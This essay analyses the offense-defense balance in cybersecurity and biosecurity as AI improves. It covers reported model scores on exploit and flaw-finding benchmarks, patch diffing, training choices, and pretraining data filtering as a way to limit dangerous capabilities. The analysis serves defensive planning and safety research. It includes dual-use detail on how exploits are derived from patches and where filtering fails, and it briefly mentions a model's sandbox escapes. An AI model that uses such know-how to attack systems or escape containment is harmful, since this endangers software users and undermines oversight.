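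Either country could be the attacker, so there is also a balance for an invasion in the other direction. Suppose that Countryland is badly exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack. Nationplace then has to spend only a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defense, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives the compound balance:

$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

To offset each dollar Nationplace spends, Countryland has to spend $3 if it is attacking Nationplace and $6 if it is defending against Nationplace. Each country therefore gets twice as much for its money by attacking, even though Countryland is at a disadvantage either way.

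If Countryland builds walls that change the 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and both countries do better by defending. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people, but the new walls remove that fear. The essay supposes that the compound balance between these two becomes 1:50. The geometric mean of 3:1 and 1:50 is about 1:4, so the overall situation among the three countries now favors attack.

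The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the balance with Stateground were any milder than 1:3, the same average would favor defense. The essay concedes that nobody knows the right way to combine balances, and that who attacks depends on strategy and context as well as price. It also uses fixed ratios, which Garfinkel and Dafoe give good reason to distrust. The example still shows that a defense can move danger elsewhere, and that a funder who considers only the threat it was meant to counter will miss this.

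How much this matters for AI depends on who is fighting. A hospital does not attack ransomware gangs, so its managers can concentrate on the cost of keeping them out. The Course Correct likewise assumes that the public is always the defender against a lone bioterrorist. Two governments with large hacking units are more like Countryland and Nationplace. Better protection for one government's networks could make its leaders more willing to attack, because they would have less reason to fear retaliation.

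The essay's practical conclusion is that people worried about AI and biotechnology put too much faith in defensive inventions and too little in political institutions, including alliances. In the example, Countryland might have done better to ally with Stateground. Buterin partly addresses this by considering how a technology distributes power as well as whether it protects. But under d/acc he still looks for technologies that favor defense in general, and walls would look like an excellent candidate.

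### How good have forecasts been?

Before 1914, most European leaders expected the next war to be quick. Prussia had won its wars under Bismarck quickly, and both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization and gain an advantage the enemy would never recover from. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance toward defense. The armies already had both technologies and still misjudged what they would do.

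The next generation made the opposite mistake. After years of trench warfare, Britain and France expected defense to dominate again, while Germany worked on ways to break a stalemate. At Geneva, American delegates had argued that tanks and mobile artillery had restored the attacker's advantage, but few others agreed, and the Americans may not have believed it themselves. Analysts of the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbors first thought that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to defense, but closer study left them unsure.

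People did better at predicting the effects of missile defense. Under nuclear deterrence, each superpower was safe because it could destroy the other's cities even after a first strike. A country that could shield its cities might strike first and survive the reply, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defenses. Some arms-control experts opposed interceptors around cities, where they could make war more likely, but favored the same interceptors around missile silos, where they could make war less likely by protecting the ability to retaliate.

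Experts could work this out before either country had an effective shield, because deterrence theory rests on a few clear assumptions about what each side can destroy. Nobody had a comparable theory of how infantry would cope with machine guns, so armies had to learn by fighting.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give a general reason for this kind of difficulty. A new form of force, such as the first modern battleships or the first phishing emails, usually calls for new tactics, which attackers and defenders work out by trial and error. An increase in an existing force is easier to analyze. When Britain and Germany raced to build more battleships, the type of ship was already familiar, and mainly their number changed.

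Fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding random input into other software, seem to be of this easier kind, because they find more of what people already look for by hand. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe discussed newer fuzzers that used machine learning to choose the input, and the systems in a DARPA contest that had found, patched and exploited flaws on their own. They feared that such tools could help attackers most at first, but expected defenders to benefit in the long run. They cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's suggestion that it will become feasible to find and patch every vulnerability in a program.

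Their longer paper was more cautious about the short run, calling the effect ambiguous because automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws. Neither paper dated the turn toward defense, and without a date or an estimate of p, almost any record of attacks over the next decade would fit the forecast. The increase in quantity has certainly come, as the flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in open-source libraries show, but this doesn't establish the effect on attacks and repairs. So even with a clear model and a familiar kind of progress, the forecast gives the order of events but not when a defender would start to benefit.

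### Does the balance change much at all?

None of this would matter much if the balance between offense and defense hardly ever shifted, and some historical evidence suggests that it doesn't. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have not taken over the internet, though they persist, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war each year fluctuated widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes.

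One possible explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invading army needs to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to keep other people out of their own computers. If everyone has to both attack and defend, a technology that helps with only one may not shift much power from one group to another.

Skeptics of this argument have obvious counterexamples. Castles made attack harder until cannons could knock them down, and machine guns made it harder again until tanks arrived. Skeptics also object that the death rate in war is weak evidence about the balance between offense and defense. Machine guns favored the defender but still killed enormous numbers of people, because generals kept ordering attacks. As weapons grew deadlier, opposing soldiers moved farther apart, which kept their casualties down but did not protect civilians in cities.

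*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a more formal reason to doubt the link between deaths and the balance. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, since a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do relatively little damage. The states do worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, because they need large armies to deter attack and any wars that break out are large. A century with many small wars could therefore have the same death rate as one with a few huge wars, even if the balance was very different.

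That result also suggests that some steps toward defense could do harm. Between states, moving from easy attack to moderately difficult attack could make everyone worse off until defenses improve further. This problem does not arise between a hospital and a criminal gang, because the hospital is not deciding how large an army to keep or whether to invade.

Scholars of war disagree with the stability argument more directly. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues from cases in Europe, ancient China and the United States that changes in the offense-defense balance can greatly raise or lower the chance of war. Europe before 1914 complicates any test of this claim, because leaders acted on the belief that offense had the advantage when defense actually did.

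The stability argument is also weaker for individuals than for states. Rapid-fire guns and explosives have increased the number of people a lone killer can murder, regardless of how they affected the balance between armies. Nuclear weapons gave offense an enormous advantage over defense, but only a few governments can build them. A long period of stability under those conditions is poor evidence about a technology that gives small groups powers once limited to states. That stability is still evidence against expecting catastrophe simply because computers or DNA sequencing have become cheap, since both have been getting cheaper for decades.

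### What a funder can ask in advance

A funder can learn a lot about a proposed tool by asking what an attacker could do with a copy. A tool that installs patches across a hospital's computers works only for someone with permission to change their software, and an attacker with that permission has already broken in. A tool that looks for flaws needs only a copy of the program, which anyone can download if it is open-source. The funder can therefore tell from the design that the patch installer is much safer to fund.

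Criminals can use the patch installer too, but mostly to protect their own machines, which makes them harder to catch without making it easier for them to break into a hospital's network. A tool is more worrying if it needs inside access to work but teaches its user something they can use elsewhere, such as an attack method that succeeds on many networks. Restricting a patch installer to system owners also doesn't restrict the underlying AI model, which may be able to find flaws too.

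Another useful test is whether the tool would still work if the other side knew all about it. Weapons that rely on surprise are nearly always offensive, and many places ban carrying concealed weapons for this reason. A zero-day loses much of its value once defenders hear of it, because they can start fixing the flaw. A patch keeps working on the machines that have it even if attackers read every line. The test wrongly rejects some good defenses that depend on secrecy, such as a decoy computer meant to trap intruders.

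A funder should then ask how much of the problem the defense can cover. A defender who finds and repairs flaws one at a time is somewhere on the rising and falling curve of the scaling model, but doesn't know exactly where. Rewriting software in a programming language that rules out a class of mistakes removes every flaw of that class, including those nobody has found. That makes it easier to predict that the rewrite will help defenders, provided the new version replaces the old one.

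It is harder to foresee who a defense would embolden to attack. Missile shields and Countryland's walls carry little risk of direct misuse, since neither can invade anyone, but both could protect a country from the consequences of its own attack or somebody else's. A funder can ask who currently holds back from attacking, why, and whether the new defense would remove that reason. Sharing the defense with the likely victims reduces the danger. If Stateground's neighbors all had good protection against disease, the walls would matter much less, because a biological attack would have little chance of succeeding.

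## Can training improve a model's defensive skills without its offensive ones?

Unlike a patch installer, a language model has nothing built in that stops attackers from using its skills. Its developers choose which tasks to train it on, but training meant for defense can also improve its offensive skills.

Anthropic has made the best-documented attempt to control this spillover. Between 2025 and mid-2026, the company trained one model to be better at defensive security, tried to make another worse at cyber tasks, and trained two more without such tasks. Its published scores allow at least a rough comparison.

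### Training for defense: Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 for defense but not for advanced exploitation, then tested it on two public benchmarks and a patching experiment of its own.

Cybench is a set of puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into or take apart systems that the organizers made insecure on purpose. With ten attempts at each puzzle, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, up from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt than Opus 4.1, a more expensive model two months older, did with ten. In one puzzle, Sonnet 4.5 had to extract a malicious program from recorded network traffic, then decompile and decrypt it. The model took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

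In the other benchmark, CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in a real open-source program and must produce an input that triggers it. On a budget of $2 per flaw, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time. With 30 attempts, which cost about $45, it succeeded on 66.7% of the programs. It also found previously unreported flaws in 5% of programs with one attempt and in over 33% with 30. If every attempt had the same 5% chance of finding a new flaw in every program, 30 attempts would have found one in about 79% of them. New flaws were evidently much easier to find in some programs than in others, and repeated attempts helped less with the harder ones.

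The model did worst at patching. Anthropic asked it to repair flaws from CyberGym and had Claude compare each patch with the one a human programmer had written. Claude judged 15% of the model's patches equivalent. The true success rate may be higher, since there is often more than one good way to fix a flaw and only patches equivalent to the human one counted as successes.

Both benchmarks test skills that attackers use. Making a program crash on demand is the first step toward exploiting it, and many capture-the-flag puzzles require a small break-in. Anthropic removed the $2 limit, reasoning that real attackers would spend more. It reported no test of the skills the team had avoided, so the results don't show whether exploit-writing also improved. They also don't show how much the team's work contributed, because that would require a second Sonnet 4.5 trained without it.

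### Exploits without exploit training: Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. The company wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. It attributed the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which it said had also made the model better at patching flaws.

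A test using the Firefox browser indicates the size of the jump. Anthropic gives the model a set of crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, all since patched. The model has to work out which crashes an attacker could use and build an exploit that copies a secret file, which requires running code that the browser's JavaScript engine should never allow. The engine runs without the browser's outer layers of protection, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over a real user's computer. Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 70.8% of trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

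"Not explicitly trained" is ambiguous. It could describe a model that practiced finding flaws, or solving general programming problems that involve memory errors, but was never asked for an exploit. Even on the loosest reading, though, Mythos Preview suggests that developers can't count on keeping a model harmless by leaving the harmful task out of its training.

### Pushing the skill down: Opus 4.7

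Anthropic took a more active approach with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released the same month. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the company said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber skills relative to its other skills.

The scores are roughly what we would expect if this had worked a little. Programming ability and flaw-finding usually improve together, but Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 only in programming. It scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests flaw-finding, it scored 73.1%, slightly below Opus 4.6's 73.8%.

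But CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, which a maintainer also needs to do before fixing it. If the experiment did hold the score down, it held back a defensive skill along with an offensive one. The next model, Opus 4.8, reached 78.1% about six weeks later.

### Leaving cyber tasks out: Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5, released that July, on any cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved a great deal on them anyway. It came close to Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time, at finding vulnerabilities, but remained well behind at exploiting them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* interpreted this gap as intentional.

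If that is right, Anthropic has come close to building what advocates of differential technology development want, a model that finds software flaws for the people who repair them but is less useful to attackers. The evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports several tests with all safeguards switched off.

- **OSS-Fuzz** starts from about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model gets fully patched software and no hints, so it has to find a new flaw and then push it as far as it can. A simple crash earns 0.2 points, and taking over what the program does next earns the full 1.0.
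- **ExploitBench** uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable version together with the patch, much as an attacker would after an update came out, and tries to run code of its own choosing. Each model gets 410 runs.
- **The Firefox test** is the one that Mythos Preview took, with 250 trials.
- **CyScenarioBench** consists of long attacks on simulated networks, with monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

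Opus 4.8 is a useful third comparison because it had no cyber training either. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| ExploitBench: runs its own code | 2 runs | 99 runs | 132 runs | 75% |
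| Firefox: full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: completes the attack | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: takes over the program | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets | 31% |

Anthropic's Opus 5 card lists Opus 4.8's flaw-finding score as 38.5%, but the earlier Mythos 5 card lists it as 61.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the Opus 5 card probably gives the share of targets where the model found nothing. The table uses 61.5%. Using 38.5% would raise the share of the gap closed only from 97% to 99%, but it would make Opus 5's improvement at finding flaws look more than twice as large as it probably was.

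### How to read the gap

The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence that a developer can separate skill at finding vulnerabilities from skill at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of programming and office work, so a shortfall in exploitation suggests a difference specific to that skill rather than a weaker model overall.

The flaw-finding half of this result is less certain than it looks. Mythos Preview found a flaw in 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was better at exploits than all three, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a flaw-finding score of only 78.7%. All four scores are close to 80%, so the remaining targets may contain nothing that such models can find. In that case, the test would not reveal a difference in flaw-finding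 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The skill itself has probably not peaked, since *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the next version improved at vulnerability discovery.

Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, because Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 did in 90.0%. But the test starts the model with crashes that another model found, so it doesn't have to find any itself. Partial progress means gaining control of a register, one of the small stores of data a processor works with, which is already an early stage of exploitation.

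In the same trials, the models differed widely in how often they completed an exploit once they had gotten partway. Opus 4.8 got at least partway in 172 trials and completed the exploit in 22 of them, about 13%. The rate was 60% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5.

On OSS-Fuzz, the difference in full exploits is based on only 17 successes, split 4 to 13. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The Firefox difference, 131 trials against 221, is much too large to be chance if the trials are independent. They may not be very independent, however, because a model picks which crash to exploit and could succeed repeatedly with the same two or three flaws.

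The comparison with Opus 4.8, however, shows that offensive skill can rise sharply without cyber training. Neither Opus model had practiced cyber tasks, yet within two months the number of ExploitBench runs that ended in full control rose from 2 to 99, and success on the Firefox test rose about sixfold. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released between the two, gained full control in none of its 410 ExploitBench runs, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says that the company did not optimize it for cybersecurity either. Other differences among these three models therefore matter at least as much as cyber practice.

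Mythos Preview further weakens the case for avoidance. It wrote working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train either model to write them. Unless Mythos Preview practiced some related cyber task, the 18-point difference must come from something other than practice on cyber tasks.

Opus 5 may be weaker at cyber offense than Mythos 5 because it is a smaller model. It costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, which suggests that it is smaller. Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 on long, independent biology research, so the larger model may be better at the hardest tasks of several kinds. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Opus 5 lacks some of the qualities of a very large model, and that it is weaker at cyber offense partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

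It would also help to know whether Mythos 5 practiced cyber tasks. If it did, the gap might show what such practice adds, but otherwise the gap can't come from Anthropic's decision to withhold practice from Opus 5. The model's scores alone can't show whether it practiced, and the Mythos 5 card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public, private and computer-generated material. The card's introduction to the cyber results covers the model's skills and safeguards but not its training.

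None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, because Anthropic's models differ in training data, general ability and probably size. A proper test would give two copies of one model equal amounts of further training, include cyber practice for only one of them, and then measure both patching and exploitation. The Opus 5 card includes capability tests of finding flaws, exploiting them and attacking networks, but none of patching, the skill defenders most need, so it could not show a gain in that skill.

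### The gap closed within weeks

The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost disappears when they attack whole networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. Opus 5 completed the attack on The Last Ones, a range modeled on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. Neither model finished a harder version with antivirus software and other basic protections, but Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than Mythos 5's.

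The institute concluded that the two models were about equally capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once they had a way in. Its ranges contain weaknesses that companies often leave open, such as outdated software and reused passwords. An attacker who can log in with a reused password does not need a new exploit, so a hospital with that kind of network would have gained very little protection from Opus 5's weakness at the last stage of exploit-writing. However, the ranges had no human defenders, and CyScenarioBench, which simulates monitoring, did show a gap between the models.

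Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows it matching or beating Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported, and Mythos 5.1 had written a full Firefox exploit in 98% of trials. In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic stated that it had not specifically trained that model for cyber tasks. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card has no such statement, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its policy. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so its gain in general ability could be enough to explain its cyber scores.

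Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model, with stronger cyber and biology safeguards on the version that everyone can use. Both versions therefore have whatever the model learned about exploitation, and Anthropic relies on access controls rather than training to keep that skill from attackers.

Opus 5.5 came out 15 weeks after Mythos 5, so even if Anthropic's training choices fully explain Opus 5's weakness at exploits, they kept the Opus line behind Mythos 5 for less than four months. A delay that short may still be worthwhile. With a constant 10% yearly risk of disaster, shortening a two-year dangerous gap by 15 weeks lowers the chance of disaster by about 2.4 percentage points. But the benefit depends on attackers having no equally good model from another developer, and it is smaller if the same training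 choices also slow defensive work. Defenders use exploits too, for instance to prove that a reported flaw is real and should be fixed before hundreds of others.

### Offense and defense rise together

Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that Mythos Preview's security skills were not a one-off. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK institute's simulated attacks on a company from start to finish. It solved about 71% of the institute's hardest isolated security tasks, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 49% for Opus 4.7. The institute concluded that the skills first seen in Mythos were a by-product of wider gains in programming, reasoning and working independently.

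Two developers reached the same level within weeks of each other, as one would expect if general progress were the main cause. This doesn't prove that it was, because both might have trained their models on similar cyber tasks. Other results suggest that general ability isn't the only factor. On ExploitBench, which scores progress on a 16-step scale, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and GPT-5.5 only 4.44, less than Opus 4.8. Safeguards could explain part of that difference, since Anthropic tested its own models with safeguards turned off and generally took competitors' scores from published results.

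One way to measure how closely different skills go together is to collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and find the single number per model that accounts for the most variation in those scores. This number is called the first principal component, and psychologists use a similar method to look for general intelligence in people's test scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this analysis to the scores of dozens of public language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97%.

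*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether progress on safety benchmarks was distinct from general progress in capability. It compared models' results on each safety benchmark with a score for their general capability, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated closely with that score. So did a test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. More capable models did better on that test, which made them more dangerous in this respect.

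A simple model shows what this means for a developer who wants only the defensive skills. Let G be a model's general ability, and let p and x be whatever it has learned specifically about patching and exploiting:

$$\text{patching} = aG + p \qquad\qquad \text{exploiting} = bG + x$$

Training for defense, as with Sonnet 4.5, is an attempt to raise p. Anthropic tried to lower x with Opus 4.7, but not with Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. But nearly everything a company does to improve its product raises G, which improves both skills. If b is 0.9 and G rises by one unit, exploiting improves by 0.9 without anyone working on it. To cancel that gain, the company would have to lower x by 0.9, and lower it again after the next advance.

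The model oversimplifies in one respect, because p and x overlap. Knowing how attackers abuse a kind of memory error helps both with writing an exploit and with checking that a patch stops it. Training that raises p will therefore often raise x a little, and trying to lower x can lower p, as may have happened with Opus 4.7's ability to find flaws.

The 80% figure still leaves more room for steering than it seems to. If general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in a skill, then the skill's standard deviation among models with the same general ability is √0.2, or about 45%, of its standard deviation among all models. The samples also mix small, old models with large, new ones, and differences that big make all skills appear to improve together. Frontier developers compare models of similar general ability, so the remaining variation matters more to them.

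In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham (2025) of the research group Epoch AI found that, after general ability, models differed most in whether they were good at long tasks with computer tools but weaker at vision and mathematics, or the reverse. Anthropic's models were so typical of the first kind that he called the dimension "Claudiness". A developer's priorities can evidently have a lasting effect on what its models do well. But patching and exploiting are much more alike than tool use and vision, so this finding is only somewhat encouraging.

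### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

When Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks, it means that it didn't deliberately train the model on them. The model still learned from a huge amount of public text in pretraining, presumably including a good deal about computer security. A more thorough approach is to remove the dangerous material before pretraining. Researchers have mostly tried this with biology, where much of the knowledge an attacker would need is in specialized scientific writing.

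O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the most complete public test, *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to know whether a model that had never read about biological threats would be harder to misuse than one that had read about them and then learned to refuse. They worked with 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and trained them from scratch so that they could control everything the models read. Filtering took two steps:

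1. A program searched each document for technical terms connected with dangerous biology. Most documents contained too few to matter and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the documents that the search had flagged and decided which ones to remove. A document can mention a virus many times and still be harmless, so this step saved a lot of useful text.

Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers also trained a model on the unfiltered data, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than any between two of Anthropic's products. After the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, the filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

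The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received the usual safety treatments after training. Those treatments mostly make knowledge hard to reach, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time. Filtering is generally more durable than teaching a model to refuse. But filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering fails against anyone who has the missing material and can give it to the model.

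*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a model that reads DNA. The researchers trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of genetic code to predict and design sequences. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. As they had hoped, the model was bad at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its guesses about how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses were close to random.

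That last result also hinders defensive work, because Evo 2 can't help a vaccine researcher predict which mutations in a human virus are likely to matter. The exclusion shows that training can remove one kind of capability while leaving related ones in place, but it separates capabilities by group of virus rather than by whether they serve defense or offense.

Filtering sometimes has a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out a wider range of weapons knowledge, including chemical and nuclear. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge with no significant loss elsewhere. The model's score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would get 25%. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove, so it is hard to predict how filtering would affect a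 model that has a lot.

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though a larger model can learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained a series of models on data from which they had removed individual words and phrases instead of entire documents. This reduced medical knowledge just as much, with less harm to the models' other abilities, because a long article on another subject could stay in the data after losing one medical paragraph. Their largest filtered model had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even that model was tiny compared with the leading ones, so the trend would have to continue a long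 way to be useful for them.

Any filter depends on labels, and at the scale of the internet some labels will be wrong. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose a method that is less sensitive to these errors. During training, they direct what the model learns from text labeled dangerous into a reserved set of parameters, which they later set to zero. What the model learns from unlabeled passages on the same subject tends to go into those parameters too, so this also removes some of what the labels missed. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than ordinary filtering. It could also suit differential access, because a developer could keep the complete model for approved users and release the reduced one without training two models.

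Filtering is likely to be harder for cybersecurity than for biology. A biological attacker relies largely on specific facts, which a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. Writing an exploit depends mostly on a general understanding of programs, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program. The most important specific fact, the location of the flaw, is in the code itself. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when someone showed it to them, and anyone attacking open-source software can always show the model the code.

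A filter could still target narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how to turn a browser crash into full control of the browser. Opus 5 was weakest at this final stage, so specialized knowledge may matter more there than general programming skill. If so, removing those accounts would hinder defenders relatively little, since they can repair most flaws without knowing how to finish the exploit. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with those texts and one without, and comparing how well each writes exploits and patches.

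## Has AI so far helped those who secure software or those who break into it?

AI has helped both groups, but at different points in the life of a software vulnerability. In 2026, software makers used it to find and fix vulnerabilities at a record rate. Since that September, attackers have used it to break into poorly secured networks more often, usually without needing a new vulnerability.

### The life of a flaw

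*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in Lunary, a platform for people who build AI products. Lunary deleted projects on request without checking whether the user had any right to them, so anyone with an account and a project's identification number could delete a stranger's project.

Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find this flaw in Lunary, because both have to notice that the code lacks a check it should make. The person who reported it gave steps for proving it, which were to open two accounts and use one to delete the other's project. Anyone who follows those steps has already carried out a complete attack. With a browser flaw, a crash is usually enough to convince the browser's maker that something needs fixing, but an attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the program.

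An attacker who finds a software flaw keeps it secret and uses or sells it, while a defender reports it privately to the company, often through a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Someone at the company then has to reproduce the problem from a report that may be unclear or incomplete, and the correspondence with the reporter can last weeks or months.

Attackers have little use for skill at writing patches. A patch may be tiny. One AI agent fixed a flaw in Lunary by adding a few words to a database command, so that it would delete a project only if the user's organization owned it. In a large program, checking that everything else still works can be harder than writing the patch.

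Finally, somebody has to install the patch. A company that runs its program on its own servers can protect every customer with one update. When customers run their own copies, each has to install the update, and some do it late. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting. Thieves published the agency's exploit in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to disrupt at least a third of England's hospital trusts, which could have installed the patch two months earlier.

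Such delays are common. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches covered flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the servers staff use to log in from home. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

### How a patch gives away the flaw

WannaCry's makers had a stolen exploit, but attackers can also work one out from a patch by comparing the versions of the program before and after it. If the new version rejects names longer than 64 characters, the old version probably mishandles them. Attackers try a longer name, work out how to exploit the failure, and look for people who haven't installed the patch. The comparison is especially easy for open-source software because maintainers publish every change, sometimes before the patch reaches users.

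Defenders have long relied on this work being slow. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, usually gives the maker 90 days to produce a patch. It then waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. That second wait protects users only if attackers can't get the details from the patch.

AI has become good at developing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench to run code of its choosing. The benchmark provides each flaw's patch. For one flaw, the model carried out a plan that one of the benchmark's creators and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

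In a related benchmark, ExploitGym, a model has two hours to exploit each of 898 patched flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw from the one it was given. The researchers had switched off some of the usual protections, and these rates would be lower with them on.

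When attackers develop exploits faster, a hospital is vulnerable for longer even if its staff work as quickly as before. Suppose the hospital takes 32 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to turn that patch into an exploit. The hospital is then vulnerable for 12 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is vulnerable for 31 days. To get back to 12, it would have to install the patch within 13 days of its release. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet.

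### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Most security benchmarks test only one of these skills, so a model may score differently on two of them simply because one benchmark is harder. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by testing all three skills on the same 40 flaws. The flaws came from 25 open-source systems, and companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each.

In the finding task, an AI agent gets a whole system with no hints and must produce a working attack. To check that the flaw is real, the researchers rerun the attack on patched versions and see whether it fails. In the exploit task, the agent gets a description of one flaw and a goal, such as deleting a particular project. In the patch task, it gets the description and must change the code so that the researchers' own attack fails while the program still passes its tests.

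Finding flaws was by far the hardest part. With up to three attempts, the best agent found them in only 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%). Agents did much better when told what the flaw was.

| Agent | Exploits the flaw | Patches the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
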